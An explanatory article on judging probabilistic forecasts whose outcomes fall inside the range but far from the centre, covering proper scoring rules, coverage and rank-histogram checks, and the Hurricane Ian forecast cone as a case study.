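# Judging a forecast distribution when the outcome falls inside it but far from its centre

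## What it means for an outcome to fall inside a forecast but far from its centre

A probabilistic forecast gives a range of values that a quantity might take, with a probability for each part of the range. Weather services issue such forecasts for temperature and rainfall, the Bank of England for inflation, and epidemiologists for the spread of disease. These forecasts are hard to check because the forecast is a distribution and the outcome is a single number. Checking is hardest when the outcome falls inside the range but far from its centre.

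Suppose the temperature at noon turns out to be 20 °C. The day before, three forecasters each issued a normal distribution. Forecast A had a mean of 23 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. Forecasts B and C both had a mean of 21 °C, with standard deviations of 0.5 °C and 0.4 °C. A's mean was 3 degrees too warm, but its 90% interval ran from 19.7 to 26.3 °C and contained the outcome. The means of B and C were only 1 degree too warm, but their 90% intervals started at 20.2 and 20.3 °C, so neither contained it.

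Which forecast ranks best depends on the measure. Counting hits and misses puts A first, while measuring the outcome's distance from the middle of each forecast puts B and C joint first. Two widely used scores that assess the whole distribution both put B first, but the logarithmic score ranks A above C and the continuous ranked probability score ranks C above A. The rankings differ because the methods measure different things, and a few terms are needed to see which of those things matter.

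### The terms, with A, B and C as examples

A *forecast distribution* gives a probability to every possible value of a quantity. The *outcome* is the value that observers record, which meteorologists call the verifying value. The *centre* is the distribution's median, which has half the probability on either side and equals the mean in a symmetric distribution such as the normal. *Spread* is the distribution's width, measured here by the standard deviation. A *central interval* leaves equal probability on each side, so a 90% interval has 5% below it and 5% above. In a normal distribution, the 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the centre, which for A gives 23 ± 3.29.

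The *percentile position* of an outcome is the probability that the forecast gave to a value no higher than the outcome. It equals F(y), where y is the outcome and F is the forecast's cumulative distribution function. Statisticians call it the probability integral transform, or PIT. For a normal distribution, it depends only on how many standard deviations the outcome lies above or below the centre. An outcome of 20 °C lies (20 − 23)/2 = −1.5 standard deviations from A's centre, which a normal table converts to 6.7%.

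| Forecast | Centre | Standard deviation | 90% interval | Standard deviations from centre to outcome | Percentile position of 20 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23 °C | 2 | 19.7 to 26.3 °C | −1.5 | 6.7% |
| B | 21 °C | 0.5 | 20.2 to 21.8 °C | −2 | 2.3% |
| C | 21 °C | 0.4 | 20.3 to 21.7 °C | −2.5 | 0.6% |

The outcome looks least extreme in forecast A, even though A's centre was the furthest from it, because A's forecaster had allowed for errors of several degrees and the other two had not.

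Weather services often have no formula for the forecast distribution and use an *ensemble* instead. *Proper scoring rules* (Ziegel, 2025) describes how they run a physical model of the atmosphere many times, each time from slightly different starting conditions, because nobody can measure the real ones exactly. They treat the runs as random draws from the forecast distribution. Of 50 runs drawn from A, about three would be colder than 20 °C, compared with about one from B and usually none from C.

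People also want a forecaster to be calibrated and sharp. *Calibration* means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies over many forecasts, so about a tenth of the things called 10% likely should happen. *Sharpness* is the narrowness of the forecast distributions. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, point out that sharpness depends only on the forecasts, while calibration also depends on the outcomes. It is therefore clear before noon that C is the sharpest of the three and A the least sharp. Whether any of them is calibrated remains unknown even after noon, because one forecast and one observation cannot establish calibration, as Thorarinsdottir (2021) explains in *Forecast evaluation I*.

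Gneiting and colleagues propose making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration, and much of the field has adopted this aim. Calibration comes first, so C's narrowness is a merit only if outcomes fall outside that forecaster's 90% intervals about one time in ten. If they fall outside half the time, the intervals are narrow because C is overconfident.

### "It was within the range" and "the best estimate was wrong"

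A's forecaster can point out that 20 °C was within the range, and a critic can reply that the best estimate was wrong by 3 degrees. Both are right, and their claims are compatible, because forecast A gave a 62% probability to a miss of more than 1 degree and a 13% probability to a miss of 3 degrees or more. A forecaster who issues a distribution expects the centre to be wrong nearly always, so what matters is how large the misses are and how often they occur.

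Being within the range means less than it seems to, because the forecaster could have reported a wider or narrower range from the same distribution. At the 90% level, only A's interval contains 20 °C. At 80%, none of the three does (A's runs from 20.4 to 25.6 °C). At 99%, all three do, C's by only a few hundredths of a degree.

People who read forecasts pay close attention to these movable boundaries. Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), in *The boundary effect*, asked 248 American adults to rate two geologists' flood forecasts from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct). One geologist gave a 50% probability to water reaching 4 to 7 km from the river, and the other gave a 90% probability to 2 to 9 km. Both intervals could easily come from the same forecast distribution, since a normal distribution with a mean of 5.5 km and a standard deviation a little over 2 km gives roughly these probabilities.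 But when the water reached a distance inside the wide interval and outside the narrow one, participants rated the wide forecast 6.1 on average and the narrow one 3.2.

Another of their experiments is close to the comparison of A with B. Some students read a forecast that water would reach 2 to 8 km, with 5 km most likely, and others read a forecast of 5 to 7 km, with 6 km most likely. The water then reached 8 km. Students rated the wide forecast about 5 out of 7 and the narrow one about 3.5, although the narrow one's best estimate was closer. In a further experiment, a hydrologist forecast only a single number, a 40 cm rise in a lake. Her average rating was 6.5 when the lake rose 40 cm but 3.6 when it rose 60 cm. For the same outcomes, the rating of a colleague who had forecast 20 to 60 cm fell only from 5.7 to 5.2. People seem to judge a forecast by whether the outcome falls within its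 range, and to use the distance from the central estimate when no range is given.

Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, report an earlier study in which respondents compared two estimates of the number of countries in the United Nations in 1987, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300". Respondents knew that the right answer was 159, yet 90% of them preferred the first estimate, which missed. Yaniv and Foster explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. They measure accuracy by dividing the error by the width of the interval, and a result of 0.5 or less means the outcome fell inside it. The 90% intervals score 0.46 for A, 0.61 for B and 0.76 for C. Informativeness depends only on width, so "50 to 300" is much less informative than "140 to 150".

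The two groups of researchers got opposite verdicts, probably in part because one asked "how correct?" and the other asked "which is better?" The difference in width may also have mattered, since the wide flood forecast in the student experiment was three times as wide as the narrow one, while the wide United Nations estimate was 25 times as wide. Whatever the reason, there is no stable intuitive rule for A, B and C.

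### How an outcome comes to be off centre

The simplest explanation is chance. Theorists compare forecasts with the *ideal forecast*, the true distribution of the outcome given the available information. Even when a forecast is ideal, outcomes fall far from its centre as often as the forecast implies. If A was ideal, the outcome would be at least 3 degrees from the centre about one day in seven or eight. If B was ideal, it would be at least 1 degree away one day in 22. The corresponding figure for C is one day in 81. Chance is therefore a plausible explanation for A and a much less plausible, though still possible, one for C.

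The forecaster may also have a *bias*, meaning that the centres of the forecasts are systematically displaced from the outcomes. Perhaps A's forecaster predicts too high a temperature every day. A single miss is not a bias, and can be much larger than one. The meteorologists' website *Forecast verification* gives an example of ten daily temperature forecasts, with errors ranging from 6 degrees too warm, on the first day, to 4 degrees too cold. The average size of the error is 2.8 degrees, but the bias is only 0.8 degrees because the warm and cold errors largely cancel.

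Alternatively, the centre may be right and the spread wrong. If B's forecaster should have stated a standard deviation of 1 degree instead of 0.5, then 20 °C belonged at about the 16% position, which is unremarkable. Too narrow a spread is a common fault. Ziegel notes that raw weather ensembles are usually both biased and too narrow, which is why meteorologists correct them statistically before use. Too narrow a spread makes outcomes fall more often near both ends of the forecast, whereas a bias shifts them towards one end. A single outcome can fall towards only one end, so it cannot distinguish between the two faults. Too wide a spread keeps outcomes near the middle, so an off-centre outcome is, if anything, slight evidence that the spread is not too wide.

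The remaining possibility is that the forecaster lacked information that others had, such as a change in the wind. In a simple model from Gneiting and colleagues, the state of the atmosphere each day is a number μ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The ideal forecaster knows μ and forecasts the second distribution. A "climatological" forecaster knows only the historical record and forecasts a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2 every day. On a day when μ and the outcome are both −2, the outcome falls at the centre of the ideal forecast but at about the 8% position of the climatological one, not far from where 20 °C fell in A.

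The climatological forecaster is calibrated, because over many days the stated probabilities match the frequencies. There is no bias to remove and no spread to adjust, but the forecasts are less informative than they could have been. *Probabilistic Forecasting* (Gneiting and Katzfuss, 2014) qualifies the aim of sharpness subject to calibration with the phrase "on the basis of the available information set". Whether to blame a forecaster for an off-centre outcome therefore depends on what that forecaster could have known, and no statistic computed from the forecast and the outcome includes that information.

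More than one of these explanations can be true at once. B's forecaster may have known about the wind and used that knowledge to put the centre in a better place, but then been far too sure of the resulting forecast.

### Proper scoring rules

The *Forecast verification* site summarises a 1993 essay by the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who distinguished three ways a forecast can be good: it can match the forecaster's own best judgement, match what happened, or help somebody make a decision. A badly designed score for how well forecasts match what happened can keep them from matching the forecaster's judgement, because it rewards forecasters for stating something they do not believe.

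Proper scoring rules exist to prevent this. A scoring rule gives a penalty S(P, y) to the forecast distribution P when the outcome is y, and lower is better. (Some authors reverse the sign.) Write S(P, Q) for the expected penalty of P when the outcome really comes from the distribution Q. The rule is *proper* if

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q,

and *strictly proper* if the two sides are equal only when P and Q are the same distribution. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the first clear statement of the idea to John McCarthy in 1956, and explain it through a forecasting tournament. A forecaster who believes Q and wants the lowest expected penalty can do no better than to state Q. If the rule is strictly proper, anything else does worse.

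The inequality applies to expected penalties, so a bad forecast can beat an ideal one on any one day. Even if A was ideal, an overconfident forecast centred at 20 °C with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C would have scored very well at noon.

Strictly proper scores also reward information. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, proved that an ideal forecast from a larger body of information has an expected score at least as good as one from a smaller body. Ziegel illustrates this with 200 simulated yes-or-no events whose probability depends on two quantities. Four forecasters each state the correct probability given what they know. Their penalty is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 or 0). The forecaster who knows neither quantity always states 50% and averages 0.250. The two who know one quantity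 each average 0.213 and 0.167, and the one who knows both averages 0.116.

With the definition in hand, it is easy to see what is wrong with the two intuitive verdicts on A, B and C.

If the true distribution has mean μ and standard deviation σ, a forecast with mean m has an expected squared error of (m − μ)² + σ². This does not depend on the forecast's own spread, so B and C tie. A forecast with mean 21 °C and a standard deviation of 0.01 °C would tie with them too, even though 20 °C would be a hundred standard deviations from its mean and have a practically zero probability. The squared error is proper, since nobody gains by misstating the mean, but it is not strictly proper. Holzmann and Eulert note that evaluating the complete distribution requires a strictly proper rule.

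A rule that scores only whether the outcome falls inside the interval is worse, because it is not proper. Let the penalty be 1 when the outcome falls outside the 90% interval and 0 when it falls inside. A forecaster who believes A and states A expects a penalty of 0.10. If the same forecaster states a standard deviation of 10 degrees instead of 2, the interval stretches from 6.6 to 39.4 °C and the expected penalty drops almost to zero. The forecaster can therefore lower the expected penalty by overstating the uncertainty, and can minimise it by stating an unlimited range. Something similar happened in an experiment by Yaniv and Foster, in which 44 students answered 42 general-knowledge questions by marking an interval on a scale of their choice. The coarsest scale, meant for students who knew nothing about the topic, had a single interval covering all possible answers, so it always contained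 the correct one. Excluding the answers on that scale lowers the average hit rate from 55% to 46%.

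## Coverage checks: counting how often outcomes fall inside the range

Counting hits becomes useful when the count is compared with the forecaster's stated probability. A forecaster then can't pass the check by stating unlimited ranges, because 90% intervals should miss about 10% of the time.

The evaluator chooses a level, such as 90%, before any outcomes arrive, and takes the central interval at that level from each forecast. An outcome inside the interval is a hit, and one outside it is a miss. Coverage is the number of hits divided by the number of forecasts. Coverage below 90% means that the intervals are too narrow or in the wrong place, and coverage above 90% means that they are too wide. An outcome of 20 °C adds a hit to A's record and a miss to B's and C's, but the records must be much longer before the evaluator can judge any of the three.

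The number of forecasts needed to check coverage depends on chance variation. If each of N independent outcomes has a probability c of falling inside its forecast range, the measured coverage has a standard error of √(c(1 − c)/N). For a sound 90% interval, that is 3 percentage points after 100 forecasts, so measured coverage from about 84% to 96% is unremarkable. *Silent coverage failures in rare-event searches and a degeneracy index* (2026), which deals with such searches in physics, uses the same formula to calculate that a standard error of half a percentage point requires about 3,600 trials.

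### Testing the hit rate and the order of the misses

The standard test of the hit rate comes from Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*. If x of n outcomes miss, and the forecaster stated a miss probability of p, the test statistic is

2 [(n − x) ln((1 − x/n)/(1 − p)) + x ln((x/n)/p)].

The likelihood-ratio test compares the probability of getting x misses in n forecasts if the true miss rate is the observed one, x/n, with the probability if the true rate is the stated one, p. The test statistic is zero when x/n equals p and grows as the difference between them increases. If the stated rate is right, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so a larger value counts as evidence against the intervals. With 100 forecasts at the 90% level, any record of 5 to 16 misses passes.

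Kupiec had in mind a bank's value-at-risk, the loss that it expects to exceed only a stated share of the time, usually 1%, which amounts to a one-sided interval. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, explains how weak the test can be. Suppose a bank reports the loss that it will exceed 3% of the time as if it were the 1% figure. If profits and losses are normally distributed, the bank then sets aside 20% too little capital. Because misses are rare at the 1% level, a year of daily results contains few to count, and Kupiec found that the test would detect the error only 65% of the time with one year of results and about 90% with two.

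Intervals can also have the correct hit rate when their misses are clustered. Imagine 100 daily temperature forecasts with 90% intervals, in which all ten misses fall in a single ten-day cold spell. Kupiec's statistic is exactly zero because the miss rate is exactly 10%. But the next forecast missed nine times out of ten after a miss, and once in 89 after a hit. Sound next-day intervals would miss about a tenth of the time in both cases, because the forecaster would already know whether yesterday's forecast had missed.

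Christoffersen (1998) built a test on this comparison in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*. He objected that most earlier work tested only the overall hit rate and assumed that the typical size of errors stays constant, even where it clearly does not. When calm and turbulent periods alternate, an interval of constant width is too wide in the calm periods and too narrow in the turbulent ones. The overall hit rate can still be right, but the misses cluster in the turbulent periods. Campbell points out that four large losses in a row may be a worse sign about a bank than eight spread over the year, but the bank rules of the time only counted losses, so they penalised the eight and not the four. Christoffersen's test compares each day only with the day before, so it can overlook slower patterns. Campbell describes a later test by Christoffersen and Pelletier that uses the time between misses instead.

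Misses also cluster when forecasts overlap, even when the forecasts are well calibrated. Five-day forecasts issued on consecutive days cover mostly the same weather, so one unexpected event can cause several misses. A run of hits or misses from one event therefore provides much less information than the same number from separate events.

### The range of an ensemble

The lowest and highest members of an ensemble mark out an interval, and if the ensemble is sound, the probability that the outcome falls inside it follows from the number of members, M. A sound ensemble is one where the outcome behaves like one more draw from the distribution that produced the members. Nothing then distinguishes the outcome from the members, so when all M + 1 values are put in order, assuming no ties, it is equally likely to take any of the M + 1 places, with a probability of 1/(M + 1) for each. The draws need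 not be independent, as long as their joint distribution stays the same whatever order they come in. This property is called exchangeability, and Bröcker and Kantz (2011) take it as their starting point in *Exchangeability in ensemble forecasting*.

The outcome lies outside the range only when it takes the lowest or the highest place. That has a probability of 2/(M + 1), so the probability that it lies inside is

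1 − 2/(M + 1) = (M − 1)/(M + 1).

If an ensemble is sound, the outcome should fall between its lowest and highest members a third of the time with two members, 9/11 of the time (82%) with 10, 90% of the time with 19, and 49/51 of the time (96%) with 50. These figures hold whatever the shape of the distribution. An outcome colder or warmer than all ten runs of a model need not mean the model has failed, since this should happen on about two days in eleven even with a sound ensemble.

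Siegert, Bröcker and Kantz (2012), in *On the predictability of outliers in ensemble forecasts*, observe that the ensembles weather services run miss more often than this. In a temperature ensemble examined in *Spatially adaptive post-processing of ensemble forecasts for temperature* (2013), the range should have held 90.5% of outcomes but held only 30.4%. The range was 1.43 °C wide on average, about the same as the forecast's average error of 1.44 °C. Statistical correction largely fixed the coverage.

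Researchers compare corrected forecasts with the raw ensemble at the same nominal level, as *Truncated generalized extreme value distribution based EMOS model* (2020) recommends. *Parametric model for post-processing visibility ensemble forecasts* (2023) does this for visibility forecasts, using 96.23%, the level that matches a 52-member ensemble. The raw ensemble's coverage never reached 60%, while the corrected forecasts' coverage was within 1 to 3 percentage points of the target on average. The coverage of climatological forecasts deviated from the target by only 0.72 points on average, less than that of most of the corrected forecasts.

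### What the count leaves out

Climatology did so well because coverage, like calibration in general, does not measure how informative a forecast is. *Toward Principled Generative Data Assimilation of Turbulent Flows from Sparse Observations* (2026) gives another example, in which the task is to reconstruct a turbulent flow from a few measurements. A method that ignores the measurements and draws from the range of flows possible before they were taken also attains the stated coverage.

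A more extreme case is a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather and rolls a ten-sided die each day. If the die shows a 1, the forecaster states a range so narrow that it is sure to miss. On any other roll, the forecaster states an unlimited range. The coverage is 90% and the misses do not cluster, so the forecaster passes both Kupiec's test and Christoffersen's.

Coverage also doesn't depend on where inside the interval an outcome falls. In A's record, an outcome of 20 °C counts as a hit, just as one of 23 °C does. If outcomes kept landing at the cold end, those inside the interval would still count as hits, and only the extra outcomes that fell below it would lower the coverage. For normal distributions, the loss of coverage is easy to calculate. Suppose the forecasts are too warm by b correct standard deviations and their spread is k times the correct one. The outcome then falls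 below the interval with probability Φ(b − 1.645k) and above it with probability Φ(−b − 1.645k), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| Warm bias, in correct standard deviations | Stated spread ÷ correct spread | Coverage of the 90% interval | Misses on the cold side | Misses on the warm side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 90.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 85.8% | 12.6% | 1.6% |
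| 1 | 1 | 73.6% | 26.0% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 1.39 | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.05% |

A bias of half a standard deviation lowers coverage by only about 4 points. For A, forecasts would be 1 degree too warm every day, which anyone planning around them would want to know. Yet in 100 forecasts about 14 misses are expected, within the 5 to 16 that pass Kupiec's test, and the test would detect the bias only about a quarter of the time.

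In the last row, a coverage check would not reveal the errors, however many forecasts it included. The bias is twice as large, but an overstated spread offsets it and coverage returns to 90%. A's forecaster could be in this position. If the forecasts ran 1.44 °C too warm and the correct standard deviation were 1.44 °C instead of 2 °C, A's 90% intervals would still contain 90% of outcomes. The right forecast for noon would then have been centred at about 21.6 °C, with a 90% interval 4.7 °C wide instead of 6.6 °C.

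The remedy is to count misses below and above the interval separately. For a 90% interval, 5% of the outcomes should fall on each side. In the last row, 100 forecasts would produce about ten misses, which is the expected total, but nearly all of them would be on the cold side. If the intervals were sound, a miss would be equally likely on either side, and the probability that all ten fell on the same side would be 1 in 512.

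Researchers who assess other kinds of interval also count misses separately at each end. *Best estimator for bivariate Poisson regression* (2021), on intervals for an unknown ratio, objects to adding the two error rates because this treats an overestimate and an underestimate as equivalent. It calls for a 2.5% risk on each side of a 95% interval. *Silent coverage failures* gives a figure for each end because, in the physics searches, a fault at the lower end affects claims of discovery and one at the upper end affects claims to have ruled something out. *Dynamic prediction intervals for survival times* (2026) reports left, right and total coverage. The separate counts can differ. *Prediction of Future Failures for Heterogeneous Reliability Field Data* (2020), on forecasting how many products will break down, found that upper limits were closer to their stated coverage than lower ones.

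One-sided counts would expose a persistent bias, but the die-roller would still pass if its narrow ranges were too high as often as they were too low. The counts also don't measure how wide an interval is or how far an outcome fell outside it, both of which interval scores penalise.

### Hurricane Ian at the edge of the cone

Hurricane Ian struck south-west Florida on 28 September 2022 and caused at least 156 deaths in the United States. The landfall point had been inside the forecast's "cone of uncertainty" all along, but a public argument about the cone followed. The cone is a widening funnel on the map issued by the US National Hurricane Center, and the Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone* explains how it is drawn. Forecasters mark where they expect the storm's centre to be at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. Around each position they draw a circle large enough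 to hold two-thirds of their own errors at that lead time over the previous five years, and the outline of the circles forms the cone. Each circle is thus like a 67% central interval in two dimensions. McNoldy (2022), a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, notes that the errors used for Ian came from 2017 to 2021 and that a storm has historically had a one-in-three chance of being outside the circle at any given time.

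The centre line moved a good deal. News4JAX's *How accurate were Hurricane Ian's landfall forecasts?* reports that the first advisory, on 23 September, five days ahead, put the storm within 15 miles of the eventual landfall point. By the morning of 25 September the line pointed to the Big Bend, far to the north-west, and on 26 September to the Tampa Bay area. Ian then came ashore at Cayo Costa, a barrier island 89 miles south of Tampa. The landfall point was always inside the cone but at times on its "farthest edge", as the news agency AP's *How one computer forecast model botched Ian* put it.

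The official storm report, *Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Ian* (Bucci, Alaka and colleagues, 2023), confirms that every advisory's cone contained the landfall location. It also records a "consistent westward bias" in the track forecasts, which a count of hits cannot reveal. The report's average errors appear below in nautical miles (1.85 km each), beside the five-year averages and the radii of the circles that the Center uses in 2026.

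| Hours ahead | Forecasts for Ian | Average error for Ian | Average error, 2017–2021 | Radius of the 2026 Atlantic circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 29 | 18.3 | 23.6 | 25 |
| 24 | 27 | 32.0 | 35.5 | 39 |
| 36 | 25 | 50.9 | 47.6 | 49 |
| 48 | 23 | 67.8 | 61.4 | 62 |
| 60 | 21 | 87.6 | 78.2 | 77 |
| 72 | 19 | 110.5 | 91.3 | 95 |
| 96 | 15 | 140.3 | 125.6 | 134 |
| 120 | 11 | 141.8 | 172.1 | 200 |

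The three-day forecasts for Ian were about a fifth worse than usual, and their average error was larger than the 2026 circle's radius. The cone could still contain the landfall point because that is an easier test. Each circle is for the storm's position at a particular time, but a point on the coast can lie in the cone whether the storm arrives early or late. The National Hurricane Center cautions that checking whether a whole track stays inside the cone ignores most timing errors. A storm moving very slowly in the expected direction would pass this check even if its forecast positions were far off.

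The eight hits out of eight are also weaker evidence than they look, because the advisories of 25 September were successive updates about one storm. For checking coverage, Ian is closer to one forecast than to eight. Eight independent forecasts with two-thirds ranges would all succeed only 4% of the time, so the same record from independent forecasts might even suggest that the ranges were too wide.

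The dispute over Lee County, which includes Cayo Costa and Fort Myers, was about whether the county had been inside the cone. Officials faced questions about why the county waited until 27 September to order an evacuation. Governor Ron DeSantis replied that 72 hours before the storm "they weren't even in the cone", and the county commission's chairman made the same argument. Reyes (2022), in *Most of Florida's Lee County wasn't in the cone*, checked the eight advisories for the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Most of the county was outside the cone that day, but Cayo Costa was inside it in all eight, and Reyes rated the governor's claim "Mostly False".

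The map was the wrong basis for the decision, however one reads it. The county's emergency plan called for evacuation at a 10% chance of a six-foot storm surge, the rise in sea level caused by a storm. A place just outside a two-thirds range for the storm's centre can easily face a risk of more than 10%, particularly from a storm whose hurricane-force winds spanned 90 miles. Reyes cites a *New York Times* report that by 26 September many parts of Cape Coral and Fort Myers had a 10 to 40% chance of a surge above six feet. Surge killed 36 people in the county, according to Bucci and colleagues.

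The Center defended the cone by saying it had never been meant for this purpose. In an interview published by its parent agency, the National Weather Service (2022), the Center described the cone as a basic geographic reference for the path of the storm's centre and urged people to use the separate surge, wind and rain forecasts for the hazards. It had given similar advice the afternoon before landfall, when Landsea (2022), in *Hurricane Ian Briefing*, told the Coast Guard districts "Do not focus on the exact track" and placed the expected landfall between Fort Myers and Tampa. The briefing gave Fort Myers a 40% chance of hurricane-force winds and Tampa 45%, a much smaller difference than readers might infer from a line on a map.

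Shepherd (2022), who defended the forecast in *Forbes*, says that most people read the cone as if it were just its centre line. He quotes a tweet in which McNoldy, a specialist, mistakenly wrote of a two-thirds probability of landfall "at your location". That probability applies to a whole circle, and the probability for any one town inside it is much smaller. McNoldy and the MIT meteorologist Kerry Emanuel told AP that they wanted the centre line removed.

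Other critics blamed the forecast itself. Mike Smith Enterprises Blog's *Hurricane Ian's Forecast Fiasco* (2022) called the forecast of 23 September nearly perfect and argued that the Center should have kept it instead of following the American GFS model westward. This argument relies on hindsight, because five-day forecasts had missed by an average of 172 nautical miles in the preceding years and nobody could have known that this one was accurate to 15 miles. Other models also made the same error as the GFS. According to *Steering flow sensitivity in forecast models for Hurricane Ian (2022)*, the model forecasts all pointed to the Florida Panhandle by midnight UTC on 25 September.

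The blog's complaint that better guidance was available has more support. In the official report's like-for-like comparison, the British model was more accurate than the Center's forecasts from 36 to 72 hours ahead, and the European model was more accurate from 72 hours on, though not at shorter lead times. Most of the consensus methods, which combine several models, were more accurate than the Center through 60 hours. A forecast's range can therefore include the outcome even when the forecaster could have made a better forecast. For the season as a whole, McNoldy found in a preliminary comparison that the Center's track forecasts had smaller errors than their five-year average at every lead time, so Ian is poor evidence of a lasting decline.

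Another limitation is that the cone has the same width for every storm in a season. It was no wider for Ian, when the models' forecasts were hundreds of miles apart, than for a storm on which they agreed. Christoffersen objected to this assumption of constant error, which leaves the two-thirds figure true only on average. Many users had not understood even the average. Robbie Berg, a meteorologist at the Center, told PreventionWeb that people were surprised when a hurricane moved outside the cone, which should happen fairly often with a two-thirds range.

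The 2026 cone keeps its two-thirds definition but uses errors from 2021 to 2025, and its Atlantic circles are about 4 to 8% smaller than the year before. The National Hurricane Center is also testing a version with ellipses instead of circles, meant to contain the storm's centre 90% of the time. The higher level will put more coastal towns inside the boundary without changing the forecast track. The ellipses have separate dimensions for errors along and across the track, but they extend equally far left and right. Forecasters would still need to count errors on each side separately to notice a run to one side, as in Ian.

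## Percentile and rank histograms: where outcomes fall within the range

Counting the misses on each side separately still doesn't show where the hits fall within the interval. An evaluator can show this by recording each outcome's percentile in its forecast distribution and plotting the percentiles as a histogram. Gneiting and colleagues trace the underlying calculation back at least to Pearson in 1933 and call such checks a cornerstone of forecast evaluation.

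### Why an ideal forecast gives a flat histogram

Suppose a forecast distribution F is ideal, so that the outcome Y really does come from F. Pick any probability p, and let F⁻¹(p) be the value below which F puts that probability. The percentile position F(Y) is at most p exactly when Y is at most F⁻¹(p), so

P(F(Y) ≤ p) = P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(p)) = F(F⁻¹(p)) = p.

A tenth of the positions therefore fall between 0 and 10%, another tenth between 10 and 20%, and so on. This holds for any continuous F, whatever its centre, spread or shape. An evaluator can pool a January forecast centred at 2 °C with a July forecast centred at 23 °C, because the positions are uniformly distributed in both months.

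The evaluator draws the histogram by dividing the scale from 0 to 100% into equal bins and counting the outcomes in each. Gneiting and colleagues find 10 or 20 bins generally adequate. With 20 bins, the middle 18 make up the central 90% interval, so the share of outcomes in them is that interval's coverage. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) points out that coverage at every level, taken together, contains the same information as a "folded" histogram, which puts positions such as 5% and 95% in the same bin. Folding removes the distinction between the cold side and the warm side, so the unfolded histogram is better for finding a bias.

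For an ensemble, the evaluator instead finds the outcome's rank among the members and plots these ranks in a rank histogram, which three groups of meteorologists proposed independently in 1996 and 1997. If the ensemble is sound, every rank is equally likely, so this histogram should also be flat. *Learning Probabilistic Filters with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) proves that this still holds with ties if the evaluator breaks them at random. Ties are common in rainfall forecasts because in a dry spell the outcome and many members are exactly 0 mm. The `scores` software package divides the count equally among the tied ranks, as its tutorial *Rank Histogram* explains.

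A 50-member ensemble has 51 possible ranks, and each is often given its own bin. *On the number of bins in a rank histogram* (2020) warns that too many bins lead people to over-interpret the histogram's appearance. For instance, after 100 forecasts from a sound 50-member ensemble, each bin holds about two outcomes on average, and chance alone leaves about seven bins empty. Merging neighbouring ranks into wider bins removes most of these gaps.

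### Slopes, U shapes and domes

The scores tutorial simulates common forecasting faults. The true distribution each day is normal, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that changes from day to day. Six forecasters each issue 100,000 ensembles of ten members, so if a forecaster is calibrated, each of the 11 ranks should hold about 9.1% of the outcomes. The table shows the share of outcomes in the lowest and highest ranks, treating the variable as temperature.

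| Forecaster | Outcome colder than all ten members | Outcome warmer than all ten members | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 9.1% | 9.2% | Flat |
| Centre 0.3 too warm | 14.1% | 5.5% | Slopes down towards the warm end |
| Centre 0.3 too cold | 5.5% | 14.3% | Slopes up towards the warm end |
| Spread 1.3 times too wide | 5.3% | 5.3% | Dome |
| Spread 1.3 times too narrow | 14.0% | 14.0% | U |
| Knows only the climate | 9.1% | 9.1% | Flat |

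A bias tilts the histogram, while an error in the spread raises both ends or the middle. The forecaster in the last row has a flat histogram but is the least accurate of the six. Its average continuous ranked probability score, where lower is better, is 0.80, compared with 0.57 to 0.59 for the four miscalibrated forecasters.

Real histograms often combine these shapes. In *On the Effect of Correlations on Rank Histograms*, Marzban, Wang and colleagues examined ten-member ensemble forecasts of temperature and wind speed, made 48 hours ahead for 90 American weather stations on 1,387 dates spread over 19 years. Most of the histograms were both U-shaped and sloped.

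A U shape can also come from biases that depend on the situation, even when the spread is right, as Hamill (2001) showed in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*. For example, one of the invented forecasters in Gneiting and colleagues' paper states the correct standard deviation every day but puts the centre one standard deviation too high or too low, at random. On the days when the centre is too high, 39% of outcomes fall in the lowest tenth of the forecast, against 1% on the other days. The average is 20%, and the highest tenth also gets 20%, so the histogram looks like one from a forecaster who is simply overconfident.

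Weather that persists from day to day can produce a false slope in the histogram. Marzban and colleagues simulated 1,000 successive forecasts and outcomes from the same distribution, with a correlation of 0.7 between one time step and the next. In one run, the histogram had a slope that looked like a bias. The slope disappeared over 20 runs, because it had come from a few long spells that happened to fall on the same side. Each real station had only one history, so they resampled whole seasons and plotted how much each bin varied. *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence* (2018) addresses the same problem by adjusting a formal test of flatness for the correlation between ranks.

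Like a hit rate, a histogram doesn't depend on the order of the outcomes. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) therefore also tests whether each percentile position is correlated with the previous four. As with misses, some correlation is normal when forecasts overlap.

### What 20 °C adds to the histogram

In a histogram with ten bins, the outcome of 20 °C adds one count to the lowest bin for each forecaster, because it is at percentile 6.7 for A and below percentile 3 for B and C. With 20 bins, A's count moves to the second-lowest bin, and B's and C's stay in the lowest. In a 50-member ensemble drawn from A, the outcome would rank about 4th of 51.

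A single such count is consistent with a histogram of any shape, since even a perfectly calibrated forecast with A's spread misses by 3 °C or more 13% of the time. The split of large misses between the two sides is the useful evidence, as the expected numbers in 100 forecasts with A's stated spread show.

| What is true of A's forecasts | Outcomes at least 3 °C below the centre | Outcomes at least 3 °C above the centre |
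|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | 7 | 7 |
| Every centre 1 °C too warm | 16 | 2 |
| Centres right, but the standard deviation should be 3 °C | 16 | 16 |

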